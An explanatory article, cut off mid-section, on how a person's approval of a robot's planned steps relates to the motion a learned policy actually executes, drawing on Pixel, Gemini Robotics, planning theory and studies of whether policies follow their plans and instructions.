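# Approved Robot Plans and the Motion a Learned Policy Executes

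## How does an approved list of steps become robot motion?

Robots that take requests in ordinary language often run on two AI models. A reasoning model turns the request into a short list of steps, which a person can read or hear and approve before the robot moves. A second model, trained on recorded demonstrations, then produces the motion. It determines where to grip, which path to take, how fast to go, how hard to press, and whether to try again after a miss. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes this "dual-system" design as common among humanoids.

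After the person approves the list, the second model generates the motion about a second at a time from what the cameras show at that moment, so the person could not have approved a finished path along with the list. How much the approval covers therefore depends on how the list is turned into motor commands.

Suppose someone asks a robot to take a full mug of hot tea from a kitchen counter to a shelf, and a person is sitting in a chair beside the shelf. The robot proposes to pick up the mug, carry it to the shelf and put it down there. Few people would object to those steps, but they allow both a slow carry that keeps the mug level and well away from the chair and a quick one that swings the tea past the person's face.

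### The layers and their speeds

A model called the planner writes the list and may later revise it. The planner is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text and returns text. Planners work on a scale of seconds. Each entry in the list is a subgoal, meaning an outcome or a short command, such as "put the mug on the shelf". The approved plan is the list that a person accepted before the robot moved.

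The low-level policy, a fast learned controller beneath the planner, turns camera images, the current subgoal and often the robot's joint readings into movement commands. A policy built on a pretrained vision-language model is called a vision-language-action (VLA) model. These policies commonly produce an action chunk, a short run of future commands that covers a second or two, at perhaps 50 commands a second. Below the policy, motor controllers turn each command into joint movements and torques, typically hundreds of times a second.

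In principle, this split isn't necessary. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can steer a simulated robot hand directly from camera images, with no robot-specific fine-tuning. It succeeded in 22.48% of attempts on average across 42 simulated tasks, compared with 19.34% for the best of five trained robot policies. But most developers use both a large model and a policy, because a large model is slow and expensive to run throughout a movement, and a policy alone does not reliably track progress through a long task or change course when the task goes wrong.

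### Pixel, from request to confirmed plan

Pixel, a wheeled humanoid from Carnegie Mellon University, is a useful example because its developers published both the approval procedure and the control equations. The robot has two arms and a bending torso on a vertical lift, and it costs under $15,000 (Tao, Liu and colleagues, *Pixel*, 2026). Its planner is Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model.

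This planner only picks from a library of seven skills, each with a description, a fixed sentence for the low-level policy and a set of visual signs that the job is done. If a user asks the robot to tidy the couch pillows and then fetch a snack, the planner returns two skill names in that order. Once the user confirms, an ordinary program looks up the fixed sentence for each name. If any part of a request falls outside the library, the planner has to reject the whole request. No skill covers the mug errand, so the planner would reject it unless someone trained an eighth skill.

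Each skill covers several actions. "Fetch a snack and bring it to the person" is a single one-sentence entry in the plan. In the developers' scoring scheme, the matching test task consists of opening a drawer, taking out the snack, closing the drawer and delivering the snack to the person who asked for it. A user who confirms that entry is therefore confirming that the robot will drive across the room, operate the drawer and hand over the snack at arm's length.

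### From subgoal to policy command

Motion can first depart from the plan when the policy converts a sentence into numbers. Pixel's policy receives the fixed sentence and images from three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist. (It is not strictly a VLA model, because it joins separate image and text encoders.) The policy returns 50 sets of targets, one for each fiftieth of a second. Each set holds 29 numbers, which give the position and orientation of both hands and the head and the opening of each gripper. One second of motion therefore takes 1,450 numbers, while the sentence stays the same throughout the skill.

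The numbers missing from the sentence come partly from chance but mostly from the demonstrations. The policy starts each chunk from random noise and refines it in ten steps, so two runs from the same view and the same sentence can give different hand paths. Speed shows the influence of the demonstrations. Many of Pixel's came from people who did the chores themselves wearing sensor-fitted grippers, and the developers replayed those recordings at half speed because the robot then tracked them more reliably. That choice, made before any user confirmed a plan, would largely determine how fast such a robot carried the mug.

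Some policies add further steps in words. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a planner that issues an instruction such as packing a rain jacket into a suitcase. The VLA model then breaks the instruction into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe, and sometimes further into notes such as "move the gripper to the left". These steps look just like plan entries, but the VLA model generates them after the plan is made, so a person who approved only the planner's list would not have seen them.

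A chunk also commits the robot to its targets for a while. Pixel shortens the gap between observations of the scene by computing its next chunk while the current one is still running. *CLIFT* (Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) adapted a Google VLA model to a Unitree G1 humanoid and let each 1.6-second chunk finish before the policy produced another. If the person in the chair leans forward just after such a chunk begins, the hand keeps following targets that the policy computed from the earlier view.

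### From policy command to controller

Pixel's policy sets target poses for the two hands and the head, and a whole-body controller works out the posture of the rest of the body 200 times a second. The body has 21 coordinates (base, lift, torso, neck and two seven-joint arms), so many postures would reach those three poses. The controller chooses among them using weighted preferences. The developers set the penalty for lift motion to 20 and for torso motion to 10, compared with 1 for everything else, so the arms move first.

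The wheels follow a similar rule. While the hand targets lie within 0.8 metres of the shoulders, the controller penalises base movement heavily, so the robot mostly reaches with its arms. Once a target passes that distance, the penalty falls smoothly by a factor of up to a hundred and the base begins to roll. For the mug, a difference of a few centimetres in where the robot stands can determine whether it stretches an arm towards the shelf or drives up to the chair. The subgoal is the same in both cases, and the policy's hand targets might be too.

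These preferences include keeping the robot's own parts from hitting each other, but Tao and colleagues describe this as "soft repulsion rather than hard collision constraints", so a strong pull from the hand targets can outweigh it. None of the terms in their published controller refers to a person or to furniture, so avoiding the sitter's knees depends on what the policy learned from demonstrations.

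On the G1 humanoid this middle layer is also learned, so there are two neural networks between the approved sentence and the motors. In Chen and colleagues' system, the policy commands arm and hand angles, walking velocity and heading. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a score) turns these into commands for every joint while keeping the robot balanced.

### From controller to realised motion

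The last gap lies between the joint positions that a controller requests and those the robot reaches. Pixel's torso, head and arm joints use impedance control, which makes each joint behave like a damped spring:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) + damping × (target speed − actual speed) + gravity compensation + any feedforward torque

In free air the joint follows its target closely and the spring terms stay small. When something blocks the arm, the gap between the target and actual angles grows, and the torque grows with it. In an example with round figures that are not Pixel's, a joint with a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian that stops 0.1 radians short of its target exerts 5 newton-metres, or about 17 newtons at a hand 30 centimetres away. Nobody specified that force, which results from the stiffness setting, the target and the obstacle.

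Pixel's whole-body controller computes each new upper-body target from the previous target, without correcting it to the measured arm position, and the policy receives no joint readings. Based on the published description, if an arm comes up against someone's shoulder, the levels above joint control can detect the contact only if a camera captures it.

Grip works in much the same way. The policy commands an opening, and if that opening is narrower than the mug, the gripper squeezes with a force that depends on its stiffness and torque settings. The maximum measured force is about 93 newtons, roughly the weight of 9.5 kilograms. The developers made the demonstrators' gripper slightly softer than the robot's, so that it closes further on an object and the recording biases the robot towards a firmer hold. This bias is sensible for a heavy mug but perhaps less suitable for a paper cup.

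Chen and colleagues start from the premise that the same chunk can have different physical results, depending on how well the controller tracks it, on delays, on how much the robot gives under load and on contact with the surroundings. They do not measure this separately, but their results are consistent with it. After training on human demonstrations alone, the G1 was not dependable at tasks such as inserting a bottle into a carrier, where a small error in torso motion makes the bottle tilt or miss. Two rounds of practice on the real robot and controller raised its success rate to nearly 100%.

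### What Pixel does when a skill fails or the plan changes

Gemini 3.5 Flash also monitors each skill as it runs. Roughly every six seconds, the model receives up to four recent head-camera images, a reference picture of an acceptable result, its own last few assessments and the success criteria for the skill. It may report completion only if the latest image meets every criterion and shows a relevant change since the skill started. If the images are inconclusive, it must answer "uncertain".

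All seven sets of criteria describe results, such as the toys being in the basket with none left on the table, or the requesting person visibly receiving the jacket. None of them covers speed, force, distance from people or the number of attempts. A mug skill judged by similar criteria would pass once the mug stood on the shelf, regardless of how the robot moved it there.

If progress stalls repeatedly or the monitor detects an unsafe condition, the software pauses the robot and asks the user aloud for help. Tao and colleagues do not specify how many stalls count as repeated. Otherwise, the policy keeps trying, and the monitor uses its image history partly to track earlier attempts. Tao and colleagues do not describe the software asking the user before a second grasp, so a retry within a skill relies on the original confirmation.

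Users can pause, stop or revise the plan by voice at any time. When Pixel replans, the planner receives the unfinished part of the old plan along with the user's request. The published rule requires confirmation of a proposed plan before execution, with no exception for revisions. So the robot asks for confirmation again when the entries on the list change, but not when only the way it carries out an entry changes.

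The monitor reacts slowly compared with the robot's motion. During a 30-second skill, the policy issues about 1,500 sets of targets and the whole-body controller updates 6,000 times, while the monitor checks about five times. Each request to the model may take up to four seconds before it times out. If a hazard appears just after one check, the pause could come some ten seconds later, even if the next check catches it. A "stop" from the user may well be quicker.

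All of this describes how the system is designed to work. The success figures in the paper are for the low-level policies working on one task at a time. Policies trained on human demonstrations averaged 82.0% task progress, and those trained on remote-controlled demonstrations averaged 78.7%. The developers acknowledge that they have not systematically evaluated how well the high-level agent combines skills, and they report no test of how often the monitor detects something unsafe.

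### The same split at Google DeepMind

The main industrial example appeared on 30 July 2026, when *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Gemini Robotics 2 and Gemini Robotics ER 2. Gemini Robotics 2 is a VLA model that can control a complete humanoid, including its legs and fingers. Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning) is the planner above it. In one demonstration, similar to the mug errand, a person tells Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid to put a watering can into a bin on a bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps and places it.

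Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card, states that ER 2 builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash and outputs only text, so it cannot move a motor itself. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers can declare any VLA model or a navigation program as a tool, a function that the planner can call by name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the card for a smaller VLA model in the family, recommends separate low-level controllers below the VLA model for collision-free motion, balance and force.

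The clearest difference from Pixel is that no person confirms anything in the sample program in Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers. The software carries out each call as soon as the planner issues it and returns the result, and the planner then chooses the next call. The planner can build and revise a long plan as it goes, so there may never be a complete list of steps. A developer could easily add a confirmation step, since the developer's own code executes the calls, but by default the approver would see only one action at a time.

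Monitoring runs faster than in Pixel. Google limits video to one frame per second, and about once a second the example code prompts the model to choose whether to continue the current step, start the next or finish. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 assigns 57.4% of video frames to the correct one of five progress bands, and that it locates key moments, such as when to stop pouring, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. This is useful for moving from one step to the next, but coarse for supervising a pour or a mug moving past someone's head. The planner can also retry a failed step without restarting the task, and the sample program doesn't send that decision back to a person.

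For the mug errand on a robot built like Pixel, with an added mug skill, the decisions would fall as follows.

| Layer | What it decides | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, once per request or revision | Which skills to use and in what order | The list, before the robot moves |
| Monitor, about every 6 seconds | Whether the mug counts as delivered; whether to pause | A spoken notice of completion or a request for help |
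| Low-level policy, 50 sets of targets a second | Grasp, hand path, speed, tilt of the mug, further attempts | Nothing in advance |
| Whole-body controller, 200 updates a second | Arm and torso posture; whether the base rolls towards the chair | Nothing in advance |
| Joint and gripper controllers | Torque, and so the force on the mug or on anyone in the way | Nothing in advance |

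## What does an approved step leave undecided?

The step "put the mug on the shelf" describes a result, and any motion that ends with the mug standing on the shelf achieves it. Each of these motions is a refinement of the subgoal, and the subgoal is in effect the set of all its refinements. A person who approves the step may be approving all of these motions or only some of them.

Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, define high-level robot actions in just this way. Their "abstract operator" is a set of detailed motion plans. Since the set is infinite, they don't list its members but state constraints that every member must meet. In one navigation example, an operator contains every path that stays inside region 2 and ends in region 3. For the mug, the set would be:

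R(s) = every motion that starts in situation s and ends with the mug standing on the shelf

The situation s includes the positions of the robot, the mug, the shelf and the chair. The definition constrains only how the motion ends, so it leaves at least eight things undecided.

| Choice | One way to do it | Another way that also fits the step |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | By the handle | Across the rim, with a finger in the tea |
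| Approach side | From the far side of the shelf | Between the shelf and the chair |
| Path | Around the chair | Across the sitter's lap |
| Height | Low, over open floor | Above the sitter's head |
| Tilt | Level throughout | Tipped far enough to spill |
| Speed | Slow enough to keep the tea still | As fast as the arm can move |
| Grip force | Just enough to hold the mug | Enough to crack it |
| Release | Once the mug rests on the shelf | A centimetre or two above the shelf |

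The step refers only to the mug, so strictly speaking, an empty mug on the shelf and a wet carpet would also satisfy it. Even if each of the eight choices had only three settings, there would be 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations. Most of the choices are continuous, and several can change during the carry.

### Some acceptable motion, or every motion?

A person who says yes to the step could mean that an acceptable way of doing it exists. They could also mean that they accept whichever way the robot uses. In terms of the set, these are different claims:

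- At least one motion in R(s) is acceptable.
- Every motion in R(s) that the robot might execute is acceptable.

The weaker claim still lets a person reject a step that no motion could make acceptable, such as balancing the hot mug on the sitter's knee. But the sitter presumably needs the stronger claim, and the formal theory of planning mostly deals with the weaker one.

Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied planners that first find an outline and then fill in the details. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever the problem has a detailed solution, the planner can turn every valid outline into one without going back to change the outline. The planner keeps the outline's steps in place and inserts extra actions between them. In a longer report, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they acknowledge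 that hierarchies often lack the property in practice, so they assign a probability p to the event that an outline at one level has a workable version at the next. Even when p equals 1, this guarantees only that a workable version exists, and most of the other versions could still be very bad.

Vega-Brown and Roy use what planning researchers call angelic semantics, which values a high-level step by its best refinement:

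V(step, start, end) = the lowest cost of any motion in the step that leads from start to end

If the step contains no such motion, the cost is infinite. Even the upper bound in this scheme applies to the best motion. It guarantees that from every start in a given region, some motion has a cost of at most a stated amount, but it doesn't limit the cost of the others. More recent work in the logic of action has the same emphasis. For an abstraction to be complete, *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) requires, among other things, that if an action is possible at the high level, at least one refinement of it is possible at the low level.

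This optimism makes sense when the program that adopts a step also searches for the best way to carry it out. Pixel's policy does no such search. Even a search might not help the sitter unless the cost function reflected the sitter's interests. If the function measured only time, the best refinement could well be the quick swing past the face.

Computer scientists also use the opposite convention, demonic choice, in which a design must work whichever permitted option occurs, including the worst. *Angelic Processes* (Ribeiro, 2014) treats both conventions as ways of abstracting from detail and describes angelic choice as avoiding failure whenever possible. Approval under the demonic convention would protect the sitter, but almost no household step could be approved if the set of motions included everything physically possible. The phrase "that the robot might execute" is meant to narrow that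 set. This works for a machine with five recorded arm paths, because a person can watch all five, but a learned policy has no such list of paths.

### A probability for each motion

Reinforcement learning has a definition that fits learned policies better. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a course of action that extends over time an option and define it by three parts:

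- an initiation set, the states in which the option can start;
- a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state;
- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

The paper's example of an option is opening a door. The option can start only where there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it ends when the door is open. From the approved sentence about the mug, a person can tell roughly when the step can start and what counts as finished. The sentence omits the policy, which produces the whole motion.

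Because the policy assigns probabilities to actions, an option already amounts to a probability distribution over motions. This suggests a third reading of approval, in which the person accepts the step provided that harm is rare enough:

P(harmful motion | subgoal, starting situation, policy) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest chance of harm that the person would tolerate. This reading is needed for a learned policy because the policy's motions vary from run to run. Nobody can list them all in advance, and no clear line separates very unlikely motions from impossible ones. The distribution also includes failures, which lie outside R(s). For example, the robot may drop a mug while attempting the approved step of putting it on a shelf, and dropping the mug is not a way of carrying out that step.

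Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that 0.2% of the motions a policy produces for the mug step are harmful. A person who watches one run has a 99.8% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and after 20 runs the chance of still having seen no harm is about 96%. Over n independent runs, the chance of at least one harm is:

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ

Over 1,000 runs, the chance of at least one harmful run is about 86%, and the expected number is two. At four mugs a day, a household would reach 1,000 runs in a little over eight months. A tester who wanted a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful run would need about 1,500 trials.

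Independence is a generous assumption, because the risk would probably be concentrated in some homes. Perhaps the chair stands well clear of the shelf in nine homes out of ten and no run ever does harm there, while in the tenth home 2% of runs do. The average is still 0.2%, but the tenth household should expect about 20 harmful runs in 1,000, even though all ten approved the same sentence. A single rate for "the mug step" would mislead all ten households, so the formula has to include the starting situation.

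### One correct plan, several ways to pack a jar

*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) aims to widen the range of motions a policy can draw on. One person operated a robot remotely while another disrupted the work, for example by taking a packed item back out of its box, and the operator carried on from there. In simulation, a program caused the disruption. The researchers labelled each stretch of the recordings with the outcome of that stretch, then trained π0.5, an open-source VLA model from Physical Intelligence, on the labelled recordings.

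After training with the extra variety, the robot completed 12 of 20 grocery-packing trials, compared with 4 of 20 after training on ordinary demonstrations. On one LEGO disassembly task, the score rose from 5 to 19 out of 20. A planner gave both versions the current subtask, so the improvement came from better execution of steps that were already explicit.

In three runs of the instruction to pack a jar into a small box, the policy used three different sequences of grasps. In one, the left gripper picked up the jar, the jar ended up back on the table, and the right gripper took it by the lid. In another, the jar fell on its side, and the right gripper grasped it across the body and stood it upright in the box. The third began with the jar already on its side, and the robot held it with both grippers before making further attempts. All three runs count as successes, but if the jar had been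 the mug of tea, the second sequence would have spilled most of the tea while still getting the mug onto the shelf.

The starting position and what had just happened explain some of this variety. The policy receives its last 120 actions, about two seconds' worth in the packing tasks, so that it can tell a first approach from a retry. The chance of a particular motion can therefore change partway through a step, even if the camera image and the instruction stay the same. Sutton and colleagues allow for this in their more general options, whose policies can depend on everything that has happened since the option began.

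Kshitiz and colleagues also counted the distinct transitions in each set of recordings, such as moving a box from a large tray to a medium one. For real-world packing, with equal hours of recording, their disrupted sessions contained 125 distinct transitions and the ordinary ones 72. Recordings with the same start and end count as one transition, however different the motions, so the number of refinements must be larger still. They report success and progress but not force, speed or near misses. A policy with more ways to finish a step might also have more ways to hurt someone while finishing it, or it might avoid some accidents because it can adapt, and the study doesn't settle which.

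The same researchers tested whether good reasoning could make up for a lack of motor skill. They ran GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier OpenAI model, directly as the policy for LEGO disassembly. At each step it received camera images, the measured position of each gripper and the current subtask, and it returned a small arm movement and a gripper command. It sensibly held the structure with one arm, pulled a brick with the other, checked the image and tried again, but it completed the task in only one of nine runs. That run took 88 minutes, 81 of which the robot spent waiting for the model's output.

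In the failures, the gripper repeatedly closed beside a brick or short of it, or the arms twisted and rocked two joined bricks that needed a straight pull. Someone who read the model's plan beforehand would probably have approved it every time. That approval would have been right about the plan but little help in predicting whether the robot would succeed.

### What people leave out when they give instructions

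People don't usually spell out the details for each other either. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 participants videos of 15 manipulation tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would naturally give another person. They broke each task into events, each with an action, an object and a destination, and checked how much of this information the 750 instructions contained.

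Instructions grew much more slowly than the tasks, from an average of 9.1 words for a single event to 15.8 words for three or more. The share of the required parts that people mentioned in any form fell from 0.95 to 0.74, and the share they named directly, without leaving the listener to infer them from the scene, fell from 0.89 to 0.27. People also stopped separating the events, so the number of distinct manipulations in the instruction, divided by the number the task required, fell from 1.00 to 0.21. "Put all the yellow objects in the left bin" is a good instruction between people, and it leaves the listener to find the objects and work out how many trips are needed.

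Xu and Wu then tested three policies on 120 simulated tasks with controlled versions of such instructions. The best of them, π0.5, succeeded in 38.0% of attempts when the command named every action, object and destination. Changing one feature of the wording at a time reduced that rate by different amounts:

| What the instruction did | Loss in success, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Described an object or place that the robot had to identify from the scene | 2.8 |
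| Stated the desired outcome without the action | 4.5 |
| Grouped several manipulations under one verb | 7.6 |
| Described the objects as a set ("all the yellow objects") | 10.4 |
| Left out the object or destination | 11.1 |
| Gave only an intent, such as wanting the table clear | 15.2 |

(For the grouped and set versions, the comparison uses only the tasks that allow such wording, which are fewer.) The policy did fairly well when the scene supplied the missing detail, but much less well when it had to infer the goal or divide up the work, which a planner does when it writes an explicit list. Giving another policy, π0-FAST, the fully specified events one at a time, as a planner would, raised its success rate from 8.2% to 19.5%.

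"Fully specified" has a narrow meaning in this study, though. "Pick up the mug and put it on the shelf" would get full marks on all three measures because it names an action, an object and a destination, but it leaves all eight choices in the mug table undecided. A planner can therefore completely close what Xu and Wu call the information gap without settling anything about how the robot moves.

They also found that identical commands work better from some starting positions than others. Returning the arm to its home position between steps raised π0.5's success rate by 11.8 percentage points, and that of Cosmos3-Edge, a model that predicts video together with actions, by 5.8. An approver sees the same list whether or not the arm returns home. The arm's position at the start of a step depends on how the previous step ended, which the list doesn't include.

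### Why a plan should leave things out

In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that plans are vague because they have to accommodate circumstances nobody can foresee. She contrasts European navigators, who chart a course and try to stay on it, with navigators from Truk in Micronesia, who set off towards an objective and steer by the wind, the waves and the stars. The Trukese navigator can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe the course. In her view, all action is ultimately like the Trukese navigator's, even when it follows a plan.

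In Suchman's account, a plan is a resource that people use while acting, and it does not determine what they do. She compares it to a map, which can omit much of the terrain because the traveller will have the terrain in front of them. The traveller still has to work out how the two correspond. A learned policy is rather like the Trukese navigator, who starts with an objective and responds to conditions along the way. It has an objective and a stream of images, but it cannot produce a description of its course beforehand. Asking a person to approve the list of steps treats the robot like the European navigator, who plans a course and then follows it.

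So the planner should leave some details undecided. A step that fixed the grasp, path and speed in advance would fail as soon as someone moved the chair or turned the mug's handle to the wall. One of the jar trials shows how rigidity can cause failure. The policy trained on ordinary demonstrations kept repeating the same grasp below the lid and never got the jar off the table, while the more varied policy tried another grasp and packed it.

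But Suchman's map works because the traveller supplies knowledge that it leaves out. A human helper told to "put the mug on the shelf" knows that tea scalds and that people dislike having things swung past their faces, so the instruction needn't mention either. A robot has to get that knowledge from training. If nobody sat near the shelf in any of the demonstrations, the policy may have had little chance to learn what to do when someone is sitting there, and an approver would seldom know about the gap. Checking the list of steps afterwards won't reveal the problem either, because, as Suchman observes, people who reconstruct an action from its plan tend to overlook what was improvised.

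Flexibility is a good reason not to prescribe one motion, but a much weaker reason to permit all of them. A person could let the policy choose the path while ruling out any path within half a metre of the sitter's head. This limit would still work if the chair were moved, provided that the robot could tell where the head was.

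## Does the approved plan actually control the motion?

The plan doesn't include keeping the arm half a metre from someone's head, and the robot may also fail to follow the steps that the plan does include. Given the step "Put the mug on the shelf", it might pick up the glass beside the mug. Or it might carry the mug to the shelf only because nearly every training demonstration in such a kitchen ended that way, in which case it would have carried the mug even if the step had named the glass. A person who approved the plan and saw the robot move the mug would naturally assume that it did so because the step named the mug.

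Plan faithfulness is the degree to which the executed motion depends on the stated plan and achieves its steps. When a step is to move a mug, a robot that takes a glass instead hasn't achieved it. If the robot moves the mug but would have done so regardless of the plan, it has achieved the step, but its motion doesn't depend on the plan. Ordinary success rates measure only achievement, so researchers have had to find other ways to measure dependence.

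### Correct text, wrong object

Some recent policies use a single model to write a plan and generate the motion, which makes the two easy to compare. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built such a policy by fine-tuning π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on simulated demonstrations that Gemini had split into short steps, each with a description. Before each stretch of motion, the model writes out the whole plan, along with the steps it has finished and the step it will do next.

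On familiar tasks, the text plan was correct every time, and most failures came from the motion. In one example, the plan called for a can of alphabet soup, but the gripper closed on the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues use the term "faithfulness gap" for this mismatch between a text plan and the physical outcome of the actions that follow it. They cite earlier evidence that a pretrained model can learn to write robot plans from little data, though learning to carry them out may take more.

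Their remedy needs no retraining. It checks motions against the text before the robot moves:

1. The policy generates ten candidate action sequences for the current step.
2. A simulator plays each sequence forward to the point where the model would next write text.
3. GPT-4o, a general vision-language model, receives an image of the scene at the start, images of the predicted end state and the text of the step. It judges whether the outcome matches the step.
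4. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

With the largest training set, the check raised average success on familiar tasks from 89% to 97%. On new combinations of familiar skills it raised success from 38% to 53%, and with an unfamiliar background and camera angle from 25% to 45%. With the smallest training set it didn't help on new combinations, where success went from 18% to 16%. The check can only choose among the ten motions the policy proposes, so it can't help if all of them are bad.

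Wu and colleagues suspect that more varied training data makes a policy's motions vary more, and so makes the policy more likely to stray from its own correct plan. The check benefits from this variety, because ten different attempts are more likely to include one that works than ten near-copies are.

All of these tests ran in a simulator that could predict outcomes almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the room, including the person in the chair. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when one object hid another or when it had to judge whether the gripper was holding an object. Each query took 7 to 10 seconds, although the software ran the queries in the background and stopped as soon as one returned a pass.

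For the mug, this check would probably catch a sequence that ends with the glass on the shelf, but it would miss one that swings the tea past the sitter's face, because GPT-4o receives only the start and end of the sequence. The robot also uses the first sequence that passes, whether or not it is gentle.

### Erasing the plan

A match between plan and outcome doesn't show that the plan caused the outcome. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* about driving models that write out their reasoning. A model might write "lane keeping" and keep its lane, but compute the steering directly from the camera images without using the text. Faithfulness requires consistency between text and action, but testing whether the text controls the steering requires changing the text. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right",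 the car should turn right.

In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a robot arm. They adapted π0.5 into a two-layer system in which the planner writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint specifies a target position for the arm, whether the gripper is open or closed, and a duration. A smaller network, the executor, then generates the motion to each waypoint. Because this plan is much more detailed than a list of sentences, it might be expected to control the motion more closely.

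To erase a waypoint's endpoint, the researchers replaced the target position with the arm's current position, so that in effect the plan told the arm to stay put. They left the gripper command and the duration alone. They then measured two things. Sensitivity compares the effect of a change to the plan with the effect of chance:

S = (typical change in the actions when the waypoint changes) ÷ (typical change in the actions when only the random noise changes)

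Here "typical" means the median over 64 stretches of motion, and the images, instruction and arm position stay fixed. As in Pixel's policy, each chunk starts from random noise. Utility measures whether the plan matters for the result:

U = success rate with the intact plan − success rate with every endpoint erased

The executor barely used the endpoints. Erasing them changed the actions only 0.6% as much as drawing new noise did, and the success rate on long tasks didn't fall. On the same scale, swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281%, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%.

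Xie and colleagues first tried to fix this by feeding the target displacement into every layer of the executor. The arm then followed the endpoints closely but failed most of its tasks. The displacement to a waypoint is roughly the sum of the small movements that the executor has to learn, so the executor could do well in training by dividing up the displacement without using the images. They then supplied the displacement only in the early, coarse stage of generating each chunk. During training, they also blurred the target with random noise and sometimes removed it.

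| Version of the executor | S for the endpoint | Response to camera images, compared with the original | Success on long tasks | U, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| Displacement fed into every layer | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 |
| The same, with restrictions | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 |

(The unrestricted version also used a slower method of writing the waypoints.) High sensitivity is therefore not enough to show that a policy uses its plan well. Even the best version succeeded in about 89% of attempts after the researchers erased every endpoint from its plan, so the arm could usually finish the job without being given a destination.

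The researchers built the original executor for this experiment and trained each version only once. It is not a commercial system or the standard form of π0.5. But the cause they identify could easily arise in other systems. The executor receives images and an instruction along with the plan, and if the images and instruction are enough to infer the right motion, nothing in training forces it to use the plan.

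### When the room gives the task away

The same thing can happen with the instruction itself. If a certain arrangement of groceries always comes with the instruction to pick up the ketchup in training, the policy can learn to pick up the ketchup whenever it sees that arrangement. It will then score well on any test that pairs the arrangement with its usual instruction.

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed the instruction but kept the scene the same. For example, they changed "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" to ask for the milk, which was visible, within reach and in the training data. They used LIBERO-Object, one of four suites in LIBERO, a common set of simulated tabletop tasks. They tested π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also learn to predict video, FastWAM and LingBot-VA.

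When the instruction named a new object, the policies still went for the original one in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts, depending on the policy, and for the newly named one in only 0.5% to 13.0%. Results were similar on real robots in six scenes, where π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of attempts and GR00T in 94.2%. An observer who saw only the usual instructions would have thought that all of these policies were following them.

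The policies did process the changed words. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, GR00T's success on the original tasks in the same suite fell from 98.5% to 52.8%. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T could also identify the newly named object almost perfectly. A monitor that used this activity to confirm the target might therefore report "milk" while the arm reached for the ketchup. After fine-tuning, the internal activity was organised more by scene and less by target, but Jiang and colleagues don't claim that this causes the failure.

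Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, where the instruction clearly did determine which task the robot performed. When they gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the robot completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of episodes. With an empty instruction, it completed the same task in only 3.0% and 5.0%.

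The training scenes probably explain the difference. Jang and colleagues used LIBERO-Goal, in which all ten tasks share one kitchen layout. The layout doesn't indicate whether to turn on the stove or put the wine bottle on the rack, so a policy has to learn to use the instruction. In LIBERO-Object, the layout identifies the task. The two teams used different versions of GR00T, which may also have affected the results, but earlier work found the same contrast between the two suites with another policy, OpenVLA-OFT.

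Training a household robot on one chore in each part of the home would resemble LIBERO-Object. If every demonstration at one counter involved moving a mug, the word "mug" in an approved step might have almost no effect on the robot's motion there. The same robot might follow its instructions closely at a kitchen table where it had practised a dozen chores.

Checking outcomes before execution, as Wu and colleagues do, would help some of these policies more than others. In the changed scenes, π0.5 completed the newly named task in 11.5% of attempts, and GR00T in 0.5%. If ten candidates were independent, at least one would be right about 70% of the time for π0.5 and about 5% of the time for GR00T. Assuming independence again overstates the benefit, because a policy with a strong habit in one scene would probably repeat it in all ten candidates.

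### Editing the reasoning text

Some policies generate a line or two of reasoning before each chunk of actions, and their developers often present this text as something a person can read and correct. DeepThinkVLA, for instance, outputs text saying that the gripper is above the pot and will now grasp it, then generates ten small actions. Two teams have edited this policy's text, and their results seem contradictory at first.

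In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared the stated intention to grasp or release with how the fingers moved in the next chunk. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved by at most two millimetres in the other 76.1%. Many of the cases with little movement may be harmless, since an arm that is still approaching an object has no reason to close its fingers yet. The reversals are harder to excuse, and they were most common when the stated intention was to release.

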